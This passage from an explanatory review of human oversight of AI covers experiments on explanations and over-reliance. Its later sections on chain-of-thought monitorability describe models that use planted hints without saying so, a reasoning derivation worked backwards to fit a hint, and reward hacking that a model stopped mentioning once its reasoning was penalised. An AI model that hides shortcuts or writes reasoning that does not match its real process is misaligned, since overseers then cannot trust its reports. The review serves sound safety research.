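| Short answer | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether the AI gave a short answer or step-by-step reasoning. They did much better with the reasoning than with a list of five possible diagnoses, but the list seems to have been unusually harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options makes the list look complete, so doctors stop considering anything else.

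GPT-4's advice was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave a short answer (75%). Radiologists followed right advice about 90% of the time. They followed wrong advice about 30% of the time, so they were right in at most about 70% of those cases. On those figures, the 5-point improvement in GPT-4's accuracy would raise the radiologists' accuracy by between 1 and 4.5 points, which accounts for some of the 7.2-point gap but probably not all of it.

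Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still led to higher accuracy than the short answer (P = 0.016). When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were correct or all three were incorrect, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, and the effect was no longer significant. They point out that the second method discards the cases in which the advice mattered most.

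The radiologists may also have differed between the groups. Random assignment makes large differences unlikely, but with about 25 people in each group, a few exceptionally good radiologists can change the result. After the researchers controlled for experience, specialisation, computer skills and similar characteristics, the advantage over the short answer was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.081).

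The short answers also often contained some reasoning. They averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step versions. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. The short answer cited the mass and the other tumours, and concluded that she had metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The step-by-step version listed more findings and gave metastatic melanoma of the eye as the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compared longer, more definite advice with shorter advice more than explanation with no explanation.

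When wrong advice is considered separately, the radiology result looks much more like the others. Step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, including those GPT-4 had explained badly. Unlike the lay participants, they didn't become more willing to accept wrong ones, perhaps because they could check each step against the scan and the case description. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 was explaining its own diagnoses, whereas in the skin study its explanations supported another model's. The short answers may also have already contained the most persuasive reasons, which would leave the longer versions less room to mislead. The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters.

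GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, despite the help they got, so a hospital concerned only with accuracy would have done best to use GPT-4 without them.

### Seeing the system's answer first

In half of the skin study's experimental conditions, people saw the AI advice before making their own decision, then reconsidered each case with the advice hidden. In the other half, people decided alone first and saw the advice afterwards. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

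The order did affect how independently people decided. Seeing the advice first raised by an average of 8.4 points the share of lay people who were right only when the system was right, but the increase was not statistically significant after adjustments. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with text from GPT-4V. In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu describes this as a form of automation bias. Physicians' resistance to bad advice therefore seems to depend partly on having their own diagnosis in mind before they see the advice.

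This is a good reason to have reviewers record their own judgement first, but doing so may have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. People who have made up their minds can ignore good advice as well as bad. A hospital that wants the most accurate diagnosis from a reliable system might show its output early, but if it is counting on the doctor to catch the system's errors, it should wait until the doctor has recorded a judgement.

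### From a short task to a standing job

The advice in these experiments was wrong in roughly one case in six to one in three, so participants met errors often, as overseers would in a compliance test with planted errors. If a hospital's system is wrong once in 100 cases, a session of 12 photographs has only an 11% chance of containing an error. Reviewers who catch frequent errors in an experiment might miss rare ones in their daily work. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research suggesting that the pay needed to keep people consistently checking rises sharply as a system's errors become rarer.

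Marusich and colleagues also told participants after every decision whether they had been right, whereas a radiologist may learn of a missed bleed weeks later or not at all. Without feedback, reviewers struggle to notice that a system's explanations sound equally good whether the system is right or wrong.

Months of use could change the results in either direction. A radiologist might learn which scans the system misreads and what its reasoning tends to look like when it errs. She might also read 500 sensible explanations in a row and skip the next one. Spitzer and colleagues call for studies that follow doctors over time, since their own experiment covers a single session.

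In other respects, the experiments may make reviewers look worse than they are. Xu and colleagues gave physicians a photograph but no other information about the patient. In a clinic, a doctor could ask how long the rash had been there, touch it or take a sample, any of which could expose a wrong diagnosis that a convincing explanation had made plausible. Real consequences might also make people more careful, or more reluctant to overrule a system their employer has paid for.

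The age of the models matters too, though it is hard to say how. Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer models and got similar predictions and explanations, so they don't expect different results. But the information in their tables limits how well any model can predict whether a student will pass. On medical images, a current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, and the remaining ones could be harder for a doctor to recognise.

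In all of these experiments, people reviewed one output at a time, so the results offer little evidence about whether explanations help a safety officer who examines thousands of outputs to decide whether a hospital should keep using a system. Heat maps that mislead a reader about a single mole could still be useful to the officer if, across 1,000 photographs, they showed that the classifier kept responding to the ruler beside the mole.

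## What decides whether an explanation helps or is even read?

Written reasons may have misled lay people judging moles more than they misled radiologists partly because the radiologists could check what they read. But checking takes effort, which people tend to make only when it seems worth it. An explanation can help a reviewer catch errors by making checking easier, but if it only makes the output sound right, it gives her a reason not to check.

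### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), after several experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs). They point out that checking the explanation in those experiments often took about as much work as doing the task alone. For example, reading an AI's reasons for its answer to a comprehension question is about as tiring as reading the passage.

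A simplified version of the account fits in one line. Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *q* the chance that checking would reveal the error, *B* what correcting an error is worth to the reviewer, and *C* what checking costs her. She checks if

*e* × *q* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose a user values correcting an error at $10, checking reveals half of all errors, and her time is worth $30 an hour. A check is then worth $1, or two minutes of her time, if one output in five is wrong, but only 5 cents, or six seconds, if one in a hundred is wrong.

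A good explanation lowers *C* or raises *q*. A persuasive one may do neither, and instead make her think *e* is lower than it is. This may have happened in the MIT Solve experiment, where written reasons seem to have replaced checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

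On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest, 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than the suggestion alone, presumably because people had to trace them through the maze. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

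People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In another study, people could give up part of their reward to get an explanation, and they gave up about 2 cents more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the mazes made checking unusually easy. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake, which few heat maps or SHAP scores would provide. The AI was simulated, so the route didn't show how any real system had reached its answer. Like the factors 83 and 97, the route let a person confirm an answer however the machine found it. The experiment therefore supports giving reviewers something they can check, whether or not it explains the system.

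Written reasons can also serve this purpose. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
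| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Unlike the text in the skin study, the language model's explanations helped people both follow right answers and reject wrong ones. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a reader can test each step of the argument. But people still missed more than half of the model's errors. On a visual reasoning task, such explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than the prediction alone did, and people recovered from far fewer errors. Probabilities worked better on that task.

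### Making it harder to skip the check

Designers can also use *cognitive forcing*, which makes it harder to accept an output without thinking, for instance by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that three such designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. They helped most among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning people who enjoy thinking hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also made people less willing to follow correct advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its review screen by staff preference may pick a less effective one.

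de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tried giving people only part of an explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, though the effects varied with the difficulty of the task and people's need for cognition.

A partial explanation can help even though it leaves more work to the reader, which may seem to conflict with the maze results. A reader who has to complete the argument herself may discover that it doesn't lead to the suggested answer. But the missing part has to be small enough for her to fill in, or she may just accept the suggestion.

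A chatbot can also leave part of the work to the user. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, an answer, or both. A user who follows instructions still works through the problem, so she may notice that a step fails if the chatbot becomes less accurate. With only answers, she saves more time but would have to start solving the problems herself to notice the decline. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola questions the assumption, common among US policymakers, that having a person review the output is enough to preserve accountability.

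### Do people stop trying when the system is good?

If people check only when it seems worth the effort, they should check a better system less. Dell'Acqua models this idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and examining a candidate properly takes effort equivalent to *C* but always gives the right answer. She examines the candidate only if the AI's estimate of the chance that the candidate is good falls between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, she accepts the AI's assessment when its estimate is above 90% or below 10%.

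A more accurate AI gives more of these confident signals, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates. Her decisions are least accurate when the AI is somewhere between useless and perfect, because she examines everyone and makes no mistakes if it is useless, and has no mistakes to catch if it is perfect. Dell'Acqua assumes that effort always leads to the right answer only to simplify the mathematics. If effort made the recruiter more accurate without guaranteeing the right answer, she would make some mistakes even with a useless AI, but a better AI could still lead to worse decisions.

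Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged the candidates' mathematical ability, which a test had already measured. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others had a system that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. Those with AI knew how accurate it was but saw no explanations of its recommendations.

In this experiment, recruiters were right about whom to interview 72.3% of the time without AI, 74.4% with the 85% system and 75.4% with the 75% system. Buijsman and others cite it as showing that recruiters did worse with the 85% system than with the 75% one, but that difference was small and not statistically significant (P ≈ 0.5). The difference was borderline significant (P ≈ 0.05) only on a 10-point score that also took account of how confident recruiters were.

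The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application both without AI and with the 85% system, so the better system didn't reduce their effort. They spent 10 seconds more with the weaker 75% system, perhaps because they had to decide what to do about its advice.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions also differed in tone. Recruiters with the better system read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "well" and "some". This wording could have affected the recruiters' effort as much as the accuracy figures did. Collins also notes that the 85% system would have done much better without the recruiters, and concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

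That conclusion is reasonable if only accuracy matters, but Dell'Acqua doesn't report how many of the systems' errors the recruiters caught. Recruiters followed the better system's advice 74% of the time and the weaker one's 53% of the time. A rough calculation from these rates suggests that they corrected about half of the better system's errors and nearly all of the weaker one's. The second estimate is hard to believe because recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so both estimates need to be confirmed with the raw data. If the difference is real, oversight of the two systems differed greatly even though overall accuracy was similar.

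### When people would rather not know

What an explanation might reveal can also give people a reason not to read it. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, had people act as loan officers and decide on real loans of $10,000. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people took part. They judged borrowers in pairs, with one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk.

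In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see explanations. People whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than others to see the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations. When the experiment drew attention to fairness checks, this group was about 10 percentage points more likely to skip explanations than people on neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the information about race and gender, so a general dislike of reading can't explain it.

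Participants in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) had something to lose by reading the AI's explanations. They were more likely to override its profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that it had penalised non-White or female borrowers. Someone with a repayment bonus could protect her income and avoid feeling guilty by not reading the explanation. An explanation that was easier to understand might be even less welcome to her.

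People also misjudge how useful an explanation would be. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants what they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap was the reason for a borrower's high-risk rating. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional course. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now had good reason to distrust the rating if it was based on the gap. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when they were guided step by step through how the two pieces of information fitted together, and the increase was then 23.7%.

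This is a serious problem for oversight. Organisations often keep a person in the process because she may know something the system doesn't, but she may need training to see that an explanation would help her use that knowledge.

### Understanding just enough to interfere

Explanations can also make people too reluctant to accept recommendations. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022), DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues studied employees of a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. Some recommendations came from an interpretable model, and others from an uninterpretable one that performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable model and performed better with it.

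Interviews with 14 employees suggested two reasons. Employees thought they understood the interpretable model better than they did and changed recommendations that were fine, which DeStefano and colleagues call overconfident troubleshooting. It also reassured employees that colleagues they respected had helped develop and test the uninterpretable model. The second reason makes it hard to blame interpretability alone, since respected colleagues could help develop an interpretable model too.

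Employees may simply have left the uninterpretable model's recommendations alone, including the few that were wrong, so the higher performance also doesn't mean that they oversaw it better. But the study suggests that an employee who understands part of a model may intervene more without becoming a better judge of it.

### Telling reviewers where to look

Information can also help reviewers decide which outputs deserve their effort. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish attention signals, which flag an important decision, from action signals, which recommend what to do. Leaderonomics' edition of the article reports that both worked better than no AI support in their experiment, but that attention signals encouraged people to think while action signals replaced their judgement. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the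 (action) signals without calculating."

An uncertainty estimate can help a reviewer see which outputs are more likely than usual to be wrong, and so more worth checking, but it doesn't help her check them. That may be why probabilities worked on the visual task but were of little use on the LSAT, where people needed help with the argument.

Telling people about a system's limitations can also help. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues showed 418 people in the UK 15 skin images each. Each image had a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score for how familiar that kind of image was to the model. Participants first received different introductions to the system. One included a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same skin could greatly change the prediction.

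This warning was the only introduction that reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance. But the images people happened to see had a much larger effect than the introduction they read. People also struggled to distinguish how much they trusted a prediction from how accurate they thought it was. The study measured ratings, not how often people overrode the system, so the warning may make people's opinions more realistic without helping them catch more errors.

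### Does practice teach people to distrust a poor system?

People may not work out for themselves when a system is unreliable. In an experiment that Buijsman describes, researchers told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate, and the two groups agreed with it 81% and 75% of the time, respectively. Halfway through, participants learned how often the model had actually been right. Afterwards, they agreed with it about 75% of the time if it had been right only 55% of the time, and 85–90% of the time if it had always been right. Some agreement is coincidence, because people often reach the same answer on their own, but the adjustment was small for such a large difference in accuracy.

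In a more discouraging experiment, which its author described in The Parliament Magazine, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Ventura and colleagues likewise found no steady improvement over 15 images.

In Dell'Acqua's study, the advantage of recruiters with the 75% system over those without AI did not grow during the main task. It was 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 points in the second. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless reports that the recruiters with this system learned its weaknesses and improved. If they learned to work with it, they probably did so in the eight practice cases, where they found out after each decision whether they had been right.

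All of these experiments were short. People might learn more over months of use, but probably only if they find out which of their decisions were wrong.

### Designing the job

Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 loan decisions a day, 20 of them wrong, and one officer has five hours to review them. If she looks at every decision, she has 18 seconds for each and might catch two errors. If 15 of the errors are among the 100 decisions with the lowest confidence scores, she can review only those and spend three minutes on each. If she then catches 60% of the errors among them, she corrects nine. She would miss the five errors with higher confidence scores, so someone should also check a random sample of the other 900 decisions.

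This arrangement may also be easier on overseers. People in the grading workshops found it frustrating to check every answer, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* recommends that overseers have clear responsibilities and feel that they contribute something meaningful. Knowledge at Wharton advises organisations to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look for mistakes.

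The officer needs evidence she can check quickly for each case. A list of Ana's debts with the date of the last payment on each might let the officer notice within seconds that Ana had stopped making car payments in the spring, and ask whether Ana had paid off the loan. A sentence saying that Ana's debts are too high for her income would not help.

The bank should also look at what the officer gains or loses by finding a problem. If her bonus depends on repayments, she shouldn't get to choose whether she sees evidence of discrimination, and someone without that bonus should examine it too. She should know that she is responsible for errors. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers, who identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. They also held individuals less accountable for errors and the AI more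 accountable.

Paying the officer for every override would encourage her to reject good decisions. The bank could instead plant known errors among the cases, reward her for catching them and deduct something for unnecessary overrides. In the earlier example, a reviewer had reason to spend only six seconds on a check when one output in a hundred was wrong. If planted errors raised the error rate to one in twenty and she valued catching them as much as real ones, she would have reason to spend 30 seconds.

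## Can overseers rely on a language model's written reasoning?

A loan officer can check a list of Ana's debts against the bank's records, but people who oversee an AI agent that works by itself for hours often have to depend on what the agent writes. Many current language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch mistakes and misbehaviour, so the explanation is itself a tool of oversight. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

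*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, or 13, then adds the three sides to get 30. Working in steps like this often makes models more accurate.

Written reasoning comes before the answer, unlike a post hoc explanation, and the model produces its answer from both the question and the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore help cause the answer, but it doesn't always. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine publicly downloadable models to estimate when each model settled on its answer. This often didn't match the point where the text reached the answer, mostly because the model kept writing after it had settled. The text after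 that point is closer to a post hoc explanation. The estimates are indirect, though, and the models were fairly small.

### What "faithful" means

Reasoning is faithful if it states what caused the output. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithfulness as a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. If something in the prompt changes the answer without passing through the reasoning, the reasoning is unfaithful, however sensible it looks.

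Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a model's written reasoning to be faithful. Each step must matter, so that reversing it could change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on some hidden factor. The text must include every critical cause, though not every calculation. The reasoning must also be sound. They first write that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four conditions necessary. An overseer should drop the soundness condition, because she needs to see faithful records of bad reasoning, such as "this patient has asthma, so the risk is low".

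A right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was valid either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems after swapping the written solutions between unrelated problems. The models still answered 82% of familiar kinds of problem correctly, but they never wrote a valid solution. The experiment didn't test faithfulness, but it suggests that an overseer can't judge a model's reasoning by its record of correct answers.

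Some readers don't need a model's written reasoning to be faithful. The radiologists, for example, could check GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning against the scan. But an overseer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file, or whether it is about to cheat on a test, needs to see the agent's actual reasoning.

### Planting a hint

In an early test from 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models to see whether the answers changed. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

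Researchers now more often plant a hint. Young did this with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. If it switches to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

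The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. It ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was 69.7% over all 10,276 influenced answers. Model size explained little of the difference.

Young also scored the answers a second way, by searching for keywords and sending only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
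|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

On both measures, models usually acknowledged the hints about graders and unauthorised access, which is somewhat reassuring because overseers particularly want to know about rule-breaking. But the acknowledgement rate for the expert hint almost doubles between the two scoring methods. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then presents its answer as independent work. Judges also need a rule for vaguer wording. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) classifies reasoning as ambiguous if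 it contains "the answer is supposed to be C" without naming a source.

A model may also switch to the hinted option for some other reason. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model gets right without the hint, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

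It also matters which text people see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers influenced by a hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. If a bank's model behaved like this, a loan officer who read its reasoning might find an improper influence that Ana's refusal letter didn't mention.

### Influences that arrive through tools

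Agents get much of their information by using software tools to open emails, files and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether a model's written reasoning is as informative about what it finds through tools as about what the user tells it. In one scenario, the model gets a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material such as browsing history, and it comes either in the user's message or through a tool.

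The researchers looked at answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This is stricter than checking whether the reasoning mentions the preference. In all 15 open-weight models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the same text came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model's rate was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material.

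Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by at most 7 points. Asking them to say where information came from narrowed the gap in seven models, but sometimes only because the reasoning became less informative about user messages.

The figures probably overstate how often a real influence goes unrecorded. There were only two sides, and answers matched the user's about half the time, so some matches may have been coincidence. Even so, a developer who tests a model only with hints in the user's message may get too favourable a picture of an agent that mostly reads other people's documents.

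### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can score well by taking a shortcut, which developers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. If the model discusses the shortcut in its reasoning, developers could try to discourage the shortcut by penalising that discussion.

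*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also acted on the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the 61% as the drop in how often terms related to hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. An overseer who searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have thought the problem had more than halved when it was probably growing. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for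 every 100 shortcuts at the start.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by not writing about them. A hospital that disciplined nurses for reporting their mistakes would have the same problem. Penalising what an explanation reveals can destroy its value to the overseer, although in this case nearly two thirds of the shortcuts still showed up in the reasoning at the end. Penalising the shortcut where it appears in the program is safer, but if the developer only knows about it from reading the reasoning, the model may still learn that writing about shortcuts lowers its scores.

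*CRoS* reports that training with a reward based on scrambled reasoning can also improve faithfulness. Developers who try this should check the result with a test they didn't use in training, since a model could learn to acknowledge planted hints without otherwise becoming more faithful.

### Is imperfect reasoning still worth reading?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that overseers read a model's written reasoning alongside other safeguards, because this method, like every known method of AI oversight, lets some misbehaviour through. They also warn that the reasoning may not stay informative, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect this.

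Barez and colleagues worry that fluent reasoning gives a false sense of transparency. They imagine a driverless car that detects a cyclist, misclassifies the cyclist as a road sign and writes that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the text would look for the wrong fault. The researchers also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, central claims depended on the written reasoning being faithful. The share was higher among medical papers, at 14 of 35.

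The two positions are closer than they sound. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not to treat it as an explanation without further checks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers.

Google's figures partly support both sides. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 10% of tasks and never mentions one that it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, a task with no mention of a shortcut has a 1.2% chance of containing one. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the chance is 3.9%. Reading the reasoning is clearly worthwhile in both cases. But if the unmentioned share rises from 11.2% to 36.4% after the model changes and nobody measures it again, an overseer who relies on the old figure will think the risk is less than a third of what it is.

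Explaining an individual decision requires more reliable written reasoning than monitoring does. A monitor that catches two out of three shortcuts is useful, but a doctor who tells a patient why a system recommended surgery needs the explanation to be true for that patient.

Reading the reasoning is also useful to overseers only if it adds to what they learn from watching the agent's actions. Gema and colleagues had two other models look for signs that an answer had been tailored to the user. The newer one, GPT-5.6-Luna, did detectably better with the reasoning than without it only when the user's preference was in their message.

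Written reasoning may also become less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this lack of control as reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily keep things out of it. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have much stronger control, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet.

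By November, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Better base models can do more without writing anything down, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. In pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't accept it in exchange for more capable models.

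### Looking inside the model

If the written reasoning leaves something out, the model's internal states may still contain it. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that uses the numbers inside a network to predict, for example, whether the model will use a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, applied before the model had written any reasoning, predicted the use of hints as well as a language model that read the entire reasoning. When applied after the reasoning was complete, the probes did better than the language model.

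A probe gives the overseer a warning but no reason for it. She can use the warning like a confidence score, to decide which cases to examine more closely, and for this purpose inspecting the model's internals partly replaces an explanation. Someone has to choose what the probe should detect and find examples to train it on, so it is little help against problems nobody has thought of.

Other methods trace how parts of a network contribute to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the result would be 4. Someone who read only the derivation might have thought the model had made an honest mistake.

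In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by something like looking up the approximate sum. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues count this as unfaithful chain of thought, but the explanation came after the answer, so the case is better evidence against relying on post hoc explanations.

These problems are short, and tracing one sum is far simpler than explaining a day of an agent's work. The methods also need access to the model's internals, which a bank using a closed model over the internet doesn't have, and a loan officer would need a specialist's help to interpret the results.

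For now, these methods might be most useful to developers for checking the written reasoning. If a probe indicates that a model often used information that its reasoning never mentions, developers can warn overseers not to rely on the reasoning for that kind of task. They shouldn't train the model until the probe stops reacting, because the model might learn to use the information in a way the probe can't detect.

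## What do experts say about the link?

Experts tend to be more confident that overseers need explanations than the experiments justify. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 30 academics and practitioners to respond to a deliberately one-sided statement: "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." *AI Explainability* (2025) reports that 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed, which is 23 people if all 30 answered.

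The article concludes that explainability and oversight are "complementary, not competing", meaning that having one doesn't reduce the need for the other. This is weaker than saying that each makes the other more valuable, since two unrelated safeguards would also count as complementary in this sense. Only the panellists' reasons show how they think explainability and oversight are linked.

### Why most of the panel disagreed

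| Reason | Panellists who gave it | Link it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can't do their job without explanations | Linda Leopold (H&M), Sameer Gupta (DBS Bank) | Explanation is necessary for oversight |
| Explanations help overseers find and correct problems | Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac (Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute), Belona Sonna (Australian National University), Ben Dias (IAG) | Complements |
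| More oversight can increase the need for explanations | Yan Chow (Automation Anywhere) | Complements |
| Over time, opacity turns overseers into rubber stamps | Simon Chesterman (National University of Singapore) | Complements |
| The two serve different purposes | Ryan Carrier (ForHumanity) | Independence |
| Explanations serve autonomy, fairness and due process | Renato Leite Monteiro (e&) | Independence |
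| Users need explanations in order to trust a system | Dias, Škopac | None |

Leopold makes the strongest claim, that effective oversight "actually relies on" explainability. Gupta agrees, and warns that people who don't clearly understand how and why a system reaches its conclusions can only rubber-stamp them. Taken literally, both claims are false, because a person can check a machine's answer to 83 times 97 by doing the multiplication, without knowing how the machine got it. The claim is more plausible for decisions that nobody can check directly, such as who should receive a donor organ. But Gupta also says that explainability "ensures" that people can understand, evaluate and correct AI decisions, which comes close to saying that explanation is enough for oversight. The experiments contradict this. For example, wrong diagnoses of moles misled lay people more when they came with a paragraph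 of reasons.

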